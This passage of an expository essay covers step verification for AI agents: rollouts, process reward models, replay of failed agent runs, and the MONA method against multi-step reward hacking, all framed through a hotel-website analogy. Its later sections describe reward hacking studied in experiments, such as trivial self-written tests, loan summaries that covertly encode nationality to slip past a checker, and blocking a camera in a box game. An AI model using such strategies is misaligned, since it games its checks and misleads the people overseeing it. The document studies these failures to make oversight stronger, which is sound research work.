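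The proof is another backward induction. At the end of the task, the two policies have the same score. Suppose that after the next step, the new policy will do at least as well as the base policy from every state. The new policy takes the step that would be best if the base policy finished the task, which is at least as good as the step the base policy would have taken. The new policy then finishes at least as well as the base policy would, so it also does at least as well from the current state.

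The comparison is only with the base policy, so if that policy is poor, the improved one may still be poor. *Rollout Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Bertsekas, 2010) gives an example in which rollouts help with a moderate amount of computing. A traveller has to get from the root of a tree to one of its tips. The tree has N levels and splits in two at every fork, and some of its branches are blocked. Backward induction marks every fork from which an open path exists, but with 20 levels it has to start from over a million tips. A simple rule that takes any open branch without looking ahead is fast but often leads to a dead end. The rollout method tries the simple rule from both sides of a fork before choosing, and runs it at most 2N times, or 40 times here. On random trees, the rollout method's chance of reaching a tip and the computing it needs are both greater than the simple rule's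 by a factor of order N.

In 1996, a version of the backgammon program TD-Gammon used rollouts to help choose its moves. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, calls them a principal reason it played better than humans. He also says the main difficulty with the method is the time spent on simulations.

The improvement result loosens one condition of the original proof. A different agent from the one assumed can finish the task, as long as it does at least as well from every state it could be in. An owner who bases her certificates on a mediocre developer can keep them if a better one takes over, provided that he is better when starting from the half-finished site. A developer with more general skill may still do worse from there if he lacks the password to the old booking system.

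The result can fail if the agent changes its plans. Bertsekas's 2010 survey considers rules that produce a complete path from any starting point. A rule might produce a path that turns left at a certain fork, but produce one that turns right when it starts from that fork. The forecast that led the agent to the fork then no longer applies, and the final result can be worse than the original plan. For problems without chance events, Bertsekas's remedy is to remember the best complete path found so far and follow it until a trial finds a better one. A developer could similarly keep the plan the owner approved and replace it only with one that tests better.

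### Where each premise fails

The guarantee depends on five premises, and each case below breaks one of them while leaving the other four in place.

The outcome check must accept only good results. Suppose the hotel's site refuses any second booking made within a minute of another, even for a different room. It passes the owner's two-phone test because the second phone can't book the room, but on a busy evening it turns guests away from empty rooms. This happens even though every certificate that the site would pass was correct and the developer did everything the owner assumed he would. The induction shows at each step only that the final result will pass the check, so if the check accepts bad results, the owner can approve every step and still get a bad site.

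The verifier must also be able to recognise an acceptable state. Suppose the outcome check includes loading the hotel's twelve thousand old reservations, and the developer chooses a database that holds at most ten thousand. The owner watches a demonstration with ten reservations and approves the database. The developer then finishes the site in his usual way, which doesn't include changing the database, and the loading fails. If she had instead rejected a good database, she would have delayed the work but not accepted a bad result. A verifier can therefore avoid bad results by certifying only the states she is confident about, but this may leave the agent with no step she will accept.

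The certificate must cover every state the task reaches. Suppose the owner approves a payment company after correctly working out that the developer could finish the site whether or not customers' cards go through. In June the company stops serving hotels, and the developer has no way to deal with it. The owner correctly judged every state she considered, but the project reached one she hadn't considered. In the theorem of Bagnell and colleagues, the penalty for a poor guess is the loss that such surprises can cause. Surprises are more likely when the agent chooses steps for their high ratings, because searching for high ratings tends to turn up states that the verifier has misjudged.

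The agent that finishes the task must be the one the argument assumes, or must do at least as well from every state it could be in. If the developer hands the site to an apprentice halfway through, the owner may end up with a site that doesn't work, even if the certificates were right about what the developer would have achieved.

Finally, while doing the task, the agent must do no harm that the finished result doesn't show. Suppose the developer tests the payment page by charging real guests' cards and refunds them the next day. The finished site is exactly what the owner wanted, and nothing in it records what he did. An outcome check would catch this only if it included a record of his tests that he couldn't alter.

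Bertsekas and Rhodes had a more direct remedy. They let the engineer specify a permitted region for every moment as well as a target at the end, and called the series of regions a target tube. A spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere, for example, must land in the right place and avoid dangerous conditions on the way down. In the backward construction, they removed from each set the states outside the permitted region, and the same proof then covered the whole journey. The owner could likewise rule out any state in which the developer has charged a guest as a test, even if he could still finish the site from there. This works for harms she can name in advance and detect when they happen.

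### Whether recognising is easier than finding

If the premises hold, the verifier doesn't have to find any of the steps. The hotel owner doesn't need to know which databases exist, why the developer chose this one, or how he will write the payment page. But she must be able to recognise an acceptable state partway through the task, which can be nearly as hard as doing the work.

Suppose a verifier could recognise every acceptable state, and the agent had b possible steps to choose from at each point. She could then do the task herself by trying steps until one led to an acceptable state. Every acceptable state has at least one such step, so she would never get stuck, and she would need at most bT checks. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, anyone who could tell at a glance which positions were winning could play perfectly by checking the result of each move. Recognising acceptable states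 can therefore be much easier than doing the task only where there are too many possible steps to try. This is true of writing software but not of chess. There are far more possible payment pages than the owner could ever look at, so a developer who brings her a good one has saved her the search, even if she is an excellent judge.

Acceptable states can sometimes be recognized by a simple mark. In the counting game the mark is a multiple of four, and in Dijkstra's program it is an unchanged greatest common divisor. But someone had to find these marks, and Dijkstra wrote that finding an invariant for a loop requires "invention", while he considered other parts of programming reasonably straightforward. A verifier who can't do the task may not be able to find the invariant either, and may have to ask an expert or the agent for one. If the agent supplies it, she has to check that it stays true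 after every step and guarantees a good result at the end.

Exact recognition is difficult even in problems with complete mathematical descriptions. Bertsekas and Rhodes found that even for linear systems, which are among the simplest that engineers study, calculating the sets exactly is "extremely difficult if not infeasible" unless the sets have flat sides. They used approximations instead. The hotel owner has no equations for her developer or his code, so her list of acceptable states can only be approximate.

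For some tasks, inspecting the work partway through doesn't help at all. Emadi points out that some components can be tested only after assembly, and that a proof step that looks irregular may be valid in context. Similarly, a half-built booking site may have a database that looks odd until the payment page uses it. The sets G_t still exist for such a task, because the developer either would or would not finish well from where he is. But the owner can find out which only by having someone finish the site or by predicting the result.

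## Judging a step by letting the agent finish

The hotel owner could find out whether her developer can finish the website from its present state by letting him finish it and testing the result. One success might be luck, so she would have to restore the unfinished site and have him finish it again several times. No developer would agree to this, and he would remember his earlier attempts anyway. A language model can start each run with no memory of the others, so a program can give it the same half-finished work as often as the budget allows and count how many results pass. Each run, called a rollout, carries out the continuation that a certificate would only assume.

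This is easiest in mathematics. A program can compare the final answer with an answer key, restart from any step by giving the model the text up to that point, and throw away failed attempts without harming anyone.

### Labelling steps in mathematics

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used rollouts to avoid paying people to read solutions line by line. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which makes it a kind of value. To label a step, they gave a language model the problem and the solution so far, and had it write eight endings. They proposed two scoring rules. The hard rule gives the step 1 if at least one ending reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The soft rule gives it the fraction of endings that reach the right answer. If three of the eight are right, the step scores 1 under the hard rule and 0.375 under the soft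 one.

The process reward model was trained on hard labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 270,000 to MATH, a set of harder problems. It needs neither rollouts nor an answer key, so it can score steps on new problems with little compute.

To test it, they had another model write 256 solutions to each problem and picked the solution whose lowest step score was highest. When LLaMA2-70B wrote the solutions, the pick was right for 93.2% of the GSM8K problems and 44.5% of a sample from MATH. A reward model trained only on final answers picked correctly for 91.8% and 40.4%, and taking the most common answer was right for 88.0% and 39.4%. When two other models wrote the solutions, the advantage on MATH over the reward model trained on final answers was about two points. Current models solve far harder problems, so only the comparison between the methods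 still matters.

A problem from a Hungarian school exam shows how the two reward models could differ. One solution added six terms that each contained an 18, and wrote 90 instead of 108. The step scores fell from 0.99 to 0.53 at that line. The model trained on final answers gave this faulty solution 0.84, more than the 0.73 it gave to one that reached the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues also labelled 160 steps by hand to check the automatic labels. With four endings per step, the hard labels matched the hand labels 86% of the time. Adding more endings lowered the agreement, which they attributed to wrong steps that passed because some ending happened to reach the right answer.

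### How many trials a score needs

Suppose a model finishes correctly half the time from a certain step. The fraction of eight endings that succeed then has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 8) ≈ 0.18,

or 18 points. About 29% of the time, the step will score 25% or less, or 75% or more.

Comparing two steps is harder still, because both scores are noisy. If each has a success rate near 50% and *n* endings, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(0.5/*n*). Each step needs 800 endings for a gap of 5 percentage points to equal two standard errors. Even then, a true gap of 5 points would be measured as less than 5 about half the time. To detect it in about 98% of comparisons, the verifier would need 3,200 endings per step. A ten-step solution takes 80 endings at the eight per step that Wang and colleagues used, and 8,000 at 800 per step.

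Labels for training a reward model can be noisier than a label for deciding whether to accept one particular step, because training averages over many similar steps. Setlur and colleagues found that with a small budget, it was better to cover more solutions than to run more endings from each step. With a larger budget, reducing the noise in each label helped more.

The hard rule has a different problem, which is that it can accept wrong steps. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model still reaches the right answer 10% of the time, either by noticing the mistake or by luck. The chance that at least one of eight endings succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the hard rule usually labels the step correct. With four endings the chance is 34%, and with 32 it is 97%. Adding endings therefore makes the soft score more accurate but the hard rule more lenient. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues,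 whose soft labels moved closer to human judgement as they added endings, while their hard labels did not.

If a verifier required two successes out of eight instead of one, the wrong step would pass only 19% of the time. But a sound step on a difficult problem, from which the model finishes only 20% of the time, would have its chance of passing cut from 83% to 50%. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by the Qwen team at Alibaba, reports that reward models trained on three million labelled samples got worse as the threshold rose. Presumably many of the sound steps in the team's data had low success rates.

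These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If they all run on one misconfigured test server, they can all fail for the same reason. Emadi shows that when the outcomes of trials have a pairwise correlation of ρ, any number of them gives no more information than 1/ρ independent trials. With a correlation of 0.1, the owner would learn no more from 800 trials than from ten independent ones. Endings that a model samples separately from the same text are independent evidence of that model's own success rate. But if the verifier wants to know how a different agent would do, the model's blind spots affect every trial.

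### Right answers from wrong steps

The Qwen team also compared completion labels with other kinds by training the same small model on each kind. They tested the resulting models on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

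| Labels | Solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Picking the best of eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight endings per step | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A larger language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human judgement | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Completion labels were the worst for finding errors, even though there were more than three times as many of them as human labels. They did best on the easy GSM8K problems, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels, but on olympiad problems they scored 19.8 against 44.3. On an easy problem, a model can often reach the right answer only if the step is sound, but on a hard one it may fail whether the step is good or bad.

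The order reversed when the trained models had to pick the best of eight solutions, although the differences were small. Taking the most common answer did slightly better than all three, at 66.2%. This test counts only whether the picked answer is right, so it doesn't penalise a reward model for approving a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The team collected 521 such solutions from ProcessBench. A model trained on the labels of Wang and colleagues found the error in 3.8% of them on average across the four sets of problems, compared with 38.2% for a model trained on human labels.

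Completion labels estimate how likely the agent is to reach the right answer from a given step, but the Qwen team tested them as measures of whether the step itself is correct. A verifier who only needs the final answer to be right may still reasonably prefer them.

The difference also affects how to combine scores. The verifier could multiply the probabilities in the cookie problem because each covered only its own step, but a rollout score already covers all the remaining steps. If a model would reach the right answer 90% of the time from each of five successive steps, the chance of a right answer is still 90%, but the product of the five scores is 59%. The Qwen team found that for models trained on completion labels, the last step's score was a better guide than the product or the lowest score.

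Keeping only the solutions for which the rollouts and the language model's judgement put the first error at the same step improved the labels. About 40% of the solutions remained. A model trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the language model's judgements.

### Choosing who finishes

Setlur and colleagues call the model that finishes the rollouts the *prover* and the model in training the *base policy*. A short calculation shows why they recommend a prover of intermediate ability. They built stronger provers from one model by letting it try *K* times and keeping a correct attempt if there was one. If the model succeeds with probability *p* in one try, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

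| Tries | From a poor step (*p* = 0.1) | From a better step (*p* = 0.3) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 4 | 34% | 76% | 42 points |
| 32 | 97% | almost 100% | 3 points |

With 32 tries the prover nearly always succeeds, so its results barely distinguish better steps from worse ones. Setlur and colleagues found that four tries worked better than two or 32. When they used separate models from Google's Gemma family as provers, the 27-billion-parameter model improved more with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover.

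Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had found that larger models gave better labels. The two results may be compatible. If the 2023 models rarely recovered from a mistake, greater ability would mostly have helped them finish the task after a correct step, which makes the labels more accurate. A model that can also recover from most mistakes will finish after nearly any step, so its finishing is weaker evidence that the step was correct.

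Setlur and colleagues score a step by its *advantage*, the change it makes to the chance of success:

advantage of a step = chance of success after it − chance of success before it.

The choice between advantage and value matters when a search can keep only a few partial solutions. In the paper's example, one step lowers the chance of success by 5 points from a strong position, and another raises it by 20 points from a weaker one. A search that ranks steps by value keeps the first and drops the second, because a step's value also depends on the position it started from. The paper's search therefore ranks steps by a combination of the base policy's value and the prover's advantage. It was over 8% more accurate than writing complete solutions and choosing among them with a reward model trained on outcomes.

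They also used the combined score as a reward in training. Compared with outcome rewards alone, it raised accuracy by over 7% and needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. Using the base policy as its own prover would have added nothing, since standard training on outcomes already uses that policy's advantages. When they trained a model on a strong prover's values instead of its advantages, the model learned only to rephrase the question. This is an example of the reward hacking that can return when rollouts serve as approval in training.

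### Whether step labels are necessary

By 2023 there was good evidence that labels on individual steps helped. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared training on step labels with training on outcomes for mathematical problems, using a large reward model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels did better at every amount of data tested, from one to 200 solutions per problem. Part of the advantage over checking final answers came from solutions that reached the right answer by accident, which the paper notes may be unusually common in that set of problems.

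Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether outcomes contain enough information, in principle, to judge individual steps. Suppose the owner has records of many finished websites, which list every step but give only one total score per site. She could fit a score to each kind of step so that the fitted scores add up to the totals. These scores might still be wrong if their errors cancel, for example if the database is scored too high and the payment page too low by the same amount. But if some developers reached the same half-finished site by other routes and then built the same payment page, the errors would no longer cancel, and the fitted scores would add up to the wrong totals. With enough overlap of this kind, outcome scores can replace step scores.

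Jia and colleagues proved that the number of records needed to do this grows at most polynomially with the length of the task. Doubling the number of steps multiplies their bound by eight. Step labels could still save a great deal of data within that bound. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that process supervision would need about *n*/ln *n* times fewer examples for a chain of *n* steps, which is 6.7 times fewer for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100. It describes this ratio as compatible with Jia and colleagues' 2025 result.

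Jia and colleagues also compared the two scores a verifier can get from rollouts. If the estimates are accurate, rewarding an agent for the advantage of each step, measured with any finisher, leads to the best policy, but rewarding it for the value of each step may not. Suppose a task has two steps. If the agent begins with A, the finisher succeeds 90% of the time, whatever the second step is. If the agent begins with B, one second step always succeeds and the other always fails. The finisher picks between them at random, so B has a value of 0.5. An agent that began with B and chose the good second step would always succeed, but its values would add up to only 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Beginning with A gives 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so a reward for values favours A.

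The advantages add up correctly because each one starts from the chance of success where the last one ended. If the chance of success before the first step was *v*, the total is 0.9 − *v* for A and 1 − *v* for B. Since *v* is the same for both, the total is higher for the agent more likely to succeed.

The result about replacing step scores requires the records to contain each step, in each state, at a frequency not too far below the new agent's. When a language model writes a solution, the state is usually the entire text so far, and only one path leads to any particular text. Jia and colleagues point out that the records must then cover whole solutions, which can be exponentially more demanding. Emadi gives this as the reason their result does not apply to long chains of reasoning.

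Emadi proves that, under the assumptions of a different model, the evidence an outcome gives about an early step shrinks by a constant factor with each later step. In one example, a semiconductor line has 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers. If each stage preserves 85% of the evidence about the stages before it, the final test can be used to judge stages up to about 47 steps back. The earliest stages are beyond that limit, so the line needs at least one inspection along the way. If each stage preserves 90%, the limit is 72 steps and the final test is enough. Doubling the number of wafers extends the 47-step limit by only about four stages.

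An intermediate inspection restarts this count, because an earlier fault can show up there instead of at the end. The best schedule spaces inspections evenly if every stage loses evidence at the same rate. If the rates differ, it places each inspection as far after the last one as the remaining evidence allows, so more of them fall where evidence fades fastest. The owner of the website might check more often while the developer is converting records, since later repairs can hide where an error came from. The schedule depends on having a useful test at those points, which some components lack.

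### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

A language model can learn to check steps without step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason in writing about a solution, mark each step as valid or invalid, and then predict whether the final answer was right. They rewarded it only for that prediction. Checking the steps helps with the prediction, so the training also favoured reasoning that checked the steps well.

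Fan and colleagues used 3,200 solutions with known outcomes. Their method raised a small Qwen model's F1 on ProcessBench from 63.8 to 77.7, while training the same model on completion labels lowered it to 61.7. A related model that reasons at greater length went from 60.3 to 85.2, ahead of GPT-5.4-Instruct at 79.4 but behind OpenAI's older o1-mini at 87.9. When they removed the written reasoning and asked only for labels, the gain in step checking was 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

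The method can fail if the model learns to predict the answer without examining the steps. This seems to have happened with one older Qwen model, whose outcome predictions kept improving after its step checking started to get worse. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when the outcome predictions level off and the written reasoning gets shorter, which helped in their experiments and requires no step labels.

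Their method also worked less well on agents that search for information and use software tools. On a test of finding the first error in such an agent's work, training raised the accuracy of three models by 2.5 to 5.4 points, to between 45% and 49%. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a looser connection between steps and outcomes. If every step in a mathematical solution is valid, the answer is nearly always right, but an agent can take only valid steps and still fail because it left something out, gathered too little evidence or spent its time on the wrong search. In the hotel example, a developer might write every page correctly but forget to tell guests that the booking address has changed, so the guests can't find the site even though no step was wrong.

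### Replaying an agent's work

A verifier can investigate these failures by changing a step and letting the agent continue. Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in *ReplayRCA*, using the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents had to issue refunds, carry out product recalls and correct stock records. They collected 62 runs, averaging 66 steps, in which agents had failed repeatedly. Another model read a failed run and chose one step to replace. A program restored the shop to its state just before that step and carried out the replacement. The original agent then continued from there on its own five times.

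Canale and Soulis also had the agent continue five times from its own original step, which they called a placebo. They scored a replacement by

success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original step.

The second term corrects for successes that come only from giving the agent another try. When a randomly chosen step was replayed unchanged, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo, a verifier would have credited those successes to the replacement.

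In one run, an agent handled a customer's late deliveries but left something out of the final email. Nine of thirteen models chose to rewrite the email at step 43. With the rewritten emails, the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five with its original email. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent failed all five attempts after that change, but succeeded in three of five with the original refund.

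Five trials are too few to be confident about a single step, since the standard error at a 50% success rate is 22 points. The average over all 62 failures is more reliable. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. None of the differences between the thirteen models remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and there were five failures that no model repaired.

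Replay can also give different results from conventional labels. GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first if Canale and Soulis had scored models by how often they picked the same step as most of the others, but it ranked eighth when scored by the effect of its repairs. Replacing a step can also fix a run even if that step didn't cause the failure. In 17 of the 33 failures at the level that used images, the agent had never opened an attachment, and a replacement step that made it do so was often enough to fix the run. The original step might have been harmless, since the replacement worked by supplying a missing action.

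### What the trials require

Replay requires a way to check outcomes, restore earlier states and run trials without harm. Mathematics provides these with almost no effort, and the back office provided them too. Its outcome check compared every refund, to the cent, and every change in stock with the expected result. To restore a state, the program repeated all the earlier actions and confirmed that each produced exactly the same response as before. The trials did no harm because the customers and their money were imaginary.

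On the hotel's live site, a trial might charge a guest's card or send a thousand people a cancellation notice, and restoring yesterday's files would not undo either. The owner could run the trials on a copy of the site with test cards and invented guests, but the copy would have to reproduce everything that affects the outcome, including how the payment company responds. If the real company rejects foreign cards and the test version accepts them, the measured success rate will be too high.

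The number of agent steps required is another limit. Finishing a mathematical solution takes a few more lines of text, but an agent restarted near the beginning of a 66-step run has to repeat most of the run. Comparing two early steps with 800 trials each would take about 100,000 agent steps. This may be worthwhile for a decision that many later jobs will share, such as which database to recommend to every hotel. For most steps it is too much, and the verifier can run only a few trials and accept a rough answer.

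She may also have to decide before any trial is possible. Canale and Soulis tested this by showing five models each refund, email or other irreversible action just before the agent carried it out. A model could replace one action in the run, without knowing whether the run would otherwise fail. Four of the models also did the task with hindsight, after reading the whole failed run. Three of them showed no clear difference, but the effect of GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions fell from 45.2 points with hindsight to 30.6 without it. Without hindsight, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, and the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards.

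## Judging a step by predicting the outcome

Suppose the hotel's developer wants to email all past guests that the booking address has changed. The owner can't test the email by letting him send it, because he can't take it back. But she can read the draft, predict what will happen if he sends it, and approve or reject it on that basis. This is *foresight approval*, in which the verifier rates a step by its predicted usefulness, without observing what follows.

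A prediction is usually less accurate than a fair trial, but it can be the better guide when the outcome check has a flaw. If the developer has found a way to make a bad site pass the owner's tests, the steps that prepare for this will score well in trials, because the site does pass. The owner will predict a good outcome from those steps only if she can see how they help. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this difference. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, meaning that the training is short-sighted while the approval looks ahead.

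### Reward hacking in one step and in several

An agent is *reward hacking* if it gets a high reward in a way that its designers would not want if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns the reward. For example, a chatbot may agree with a user's mistaken belief to get a good rating. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high total reward.

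Suppose the owner has the developer write the tests for the site before building it. The developer could write tests that only check whether the home page loads, and then build only a home page. The site would pass every test with almost no work. He gains only by doing both, because a site with only a home page would fail proper tests, and easy tests don't help him if he builds a proper site anyway.

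Farquhar and colleagues expect hacks of this kind to be much harder to detect. There are more possible sequences of steps than single steps, early steps can damage the verifier's ability to judge later ones, and a long sequence can lead to situations no human has seen.

Rating every step doesn't prevent such hacks if training adds up the ratings. Suppose the owner rates thorough tests 0.9 and easy tests 0.7, and the site's score is the fraction of tests it passes. If the developer can build a site that passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones, his total is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 with thorough tests and 0.7 + 1 = 1.7 with easy ones. An agent trained on the total will therefore write easy tests, even though the owner preferred thorough ones.

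### Training on one step at a time

Let r_t be the reward for step t. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose step t so as to maximise the expected value of

r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T.

In MONA, it learns to maximise only

r^I_t + r^A_t,

where r^I_t is the reward for what the step achieves immediately and r^A_t is the verifier's approval, her estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The developer's choice of tests now depends only on the comparison of 0.9 with 0.7, so he writes the thorough ones. When he builds the site, the tests are already fixed, and he does best by passing as many of them as he can.

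An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, as long as each step looks useful to the verifier when the agent takes it. Lindner, one of the paper's core contributors, told Filan that developers already train chatbots in much the same way when they optimise one reply at a time against human ratings. With a research agent, they might stop it after an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

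The approval must not depend on observing what the step leads to. Farquhar and colleagues note that this rules out several automatic ways of labelling steps, including the completion labels of Wang and colleagues. Approval can come from most other sources, such as hand-written rules, human scores, or a model that imitates human scores. The verifier can take weeks over a rating if she gives it during training. She can also let the agent explain its step first, although the agent could then win approval with a misleading explanation.

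The agent's performance depends on the approval it receives. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected future reward when a perfect finisher completes the task, the agent learns the best possible policy. If an expert is the finisher instead, the agent does at least as well as that expert from every state. The second proof is the same one that shows rollouts improve on the policy that finishes them. Both results measure performance by the training reward, including its flaws, and the verifier has to predict the expected values.

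### Which later states the agent has reason to control

The main theorem in *MONA* is about *instrumental control incentives*. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over some part of the world if it could get a higher reward by controlling that part directly. Farquhar and colleagues find these incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. The agent has an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a reward the decision is meant to maximise.

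In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer's choice of tests affects the next state of the project and, through it, every later state. Each state affects a reward, and all these rewards count toward his choice, so he has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the later rewards don't count toward his choice, so he has an incentive to control only the state right after his step and the two parts of its reward.

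One of those parts is the approval, so he can still gain by misleading the owner about the tests he hands in today, but he no longer gains by setting things up now to mislead her next month.

The theorem describes what the agent has reason to do, but an agent can still arrive at a hack by accident. It might take the first step because it looks good for some other reason, and the second because the hack now earns immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues think this is unlikely but could not prove that short-sighted training rules out any class of hacks.

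Their counterexample has two paths of three steps each. As Lindner described it to Filan, the rewards are roughly +1, −10 and +100 on the upper path, for a total of 91, and −1, +10 and −100 on the lower path, for a total of −91. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path. One that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. One that looks all three steps ahead compares 91 with −91 and takes the upper path. So looking further ahead doesn't always lead to a higher total reward, and any general theorem would need assumptions about which tasks the agent will face.

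### Writing tests and then code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in how many later steps' rewards counted toward a choice. The agent in the first two tasks was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024 far weaker than current ones.

In the first task, the agent read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. A second copy of Gemini rated the tests. Each test earned 1 if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The program's reward was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten agents with each method from different random seeds.

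With ordinary training, the agents learned to write correct but trivial tests. Lindner told Filan that, for a problem about counting items in a list, such a test might give an empty list and expect the answer 0. A program that always returns 0 would pass. These agents earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on separate tests that the agents had not written. The MONA agents earned lower rewards but wrote programs that did better on those tests.

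The rater's instructions covered only validity and correctness. If it had followed them exactly, trivial tests would have scored as well as thorough ones, and MONA would have given the agent no reason to avoid the trivial ones. When Filan pressed him on this, Lindner thought the rater had probably favoured more comprehensive tests anyway, much as a human supervisor would find ten nearly identical tests odd without knowing what they were for. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment therefore supports MONA when the verifier slightly prefers good first steps, but doesn't show what happens when the verifier can't tell good first steps from bad ones.

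Gemini could already solve most such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues left room for improvement in training by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They acknowledge that this may have subtly affected what the agents learned.

MONA does not prevent hacks within one step. Some agents wrote programs that looked up each test input and returned the expected output. The length penalty discouraged this, since such programs tend to be long.

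### Deciding on loans

In the second task, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. The instructions asked for a summary of the most relevant factors. The agent earned +1 if its decision matched the label in the data and −1 otherwise. A separate model checked the summary for any reference to the applicant's nationality and took up to one point off the reward if it found one.

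Farquhar and colleagues made up the applications to give the agent an incentive to use nationality. Every Welsh applicant had the label "accept" and every English one "reject", so nationality always matched the label. Whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses matched it in only 70% of cases. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore get an average reward of at most 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4.

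All five ordinary agents learned to earn more than that, even though the checker almost never penalised them. To find out how, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The agents' rewards fell sharply, so their decisions depended on nationality, which the summaries had conveyed through their tone. For example, one applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. Her summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was listed as Welsh, but very little remaining disposable income when she was listed as English.

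The five MONA agents earned about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their decisions. A slanted summary helped only with the later decision, and the reward for that decision no longer affected how the agent wrote the summary.

The summaries were good even though nothing rewarded the agent for including the right facts. Lindner explained to Filan that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat most of the information. He expected some loss of performance with long applications, unless the verifier also rated the summary for completeness. He also thought stronger training might let the decision step pick up traces of nationality that had entered the summaries by accident.

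### Blocking the camera

The first two tasks have only two steps. To study longer ones, Farquhar and colleagues used a game on a four-by-four grid, in which the agent pushes boxes into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. It can therefore score higher by pushing one box in front of the camera to block its view, then pushing both into the hole.

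To set the approval, they first calculated a policy that plays as intended. A move's approval was the value of the resulting position for that policy. Blocking the camera got little approval because that policy would not use the blocked view to push in a second box.

Farquhar and colleagues then varied how many moves ahead the agent's training looked, from one to all 50. With accurate approval, the agent that looked one move ahead pushed in a single box, as intended. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, an agent had to look further ahead to play well, but within a certain range it still did so without cheating. Lindner put that range at roughly five to fifteen moves in his conversation with Filan.

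A verifier outside the laboratory would not know where that range ends, because the limit depends on how many moves the hack takes. Random errors are also mild, and Lindner said that systematically overrating moves that happen to prepare for a hack could do more harm.

In a further test, the agent started out blocking the camera every time, and MONA trained it to stop. Starting with the hack matters because MONA also affects which strategies an agent tries, and an agent that never came across the hack would look equally well behaved.

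### When a frozen model finishes the task

The experiment most directly relevant to rollouts used the loan task again. Farquhar and colleagues kept the short-sighted training but changed the source of the approval. They gave the summary to a copy of the decision-maker that was kept frozen during training, and used the reward from that copy's decision as the summary's approval, instead of a rating from a model that read the summary.

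The agent again learned to use nationality covertly, by making its summaries more or less favourable depending on nationality, and the frozen model's decisions followed their tone. Training now gave the agent a reason to cooperate with the frozen model rather than with its own later self.

The rollouts measured the value of each summary correctly. A slanted summary led to a higher reward because nationality was the best predictor of the labels. The fault was in the outcome check, which accepted decisions that the designers did not want. The rollouts used that check to score the summaries, so the fault affected the summary step too. A verifier who used only her own judgement would have had no reason to prefer a gloomier summary for an English applicant.

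This is much less of a problem with a mathematical answer key, because there are few unwanted ways to arrive at the right number. Rollouts suit a verifier who trusts her outcome check, but one who doesn't may prefer an approval that predicts the outcome less accurately.

### Six sources of approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. When approval depends more on real outcomes, the agent can usually earn a higher reward, but it also gets more credit for strategies the verifier does not understand.

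In the safest and most restrictive version, the verifier imagines finishing the task herself and approves a step if it would help her. By this standard, the hotel owner gives the developer no credit for copying the old records, because she can't convert the copy herself and would be left with the old site either way.

In the second version, she assumes that the agent will continue and predicts how useful the step will be, without observing what the agent does afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues expect that this will often be the right approach, and they describe the approvals in the main experiments this way. The owner can now give the copy credit for what the developer is likely to do with it.

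Backward induction involves answering this question about every step, but here she uses a prediction instead of a proof or a trial. She can base the prediction on his earlier jobs, but if she watches him finish this one and then rates the copy by the result, her approval depends on the outcome again.

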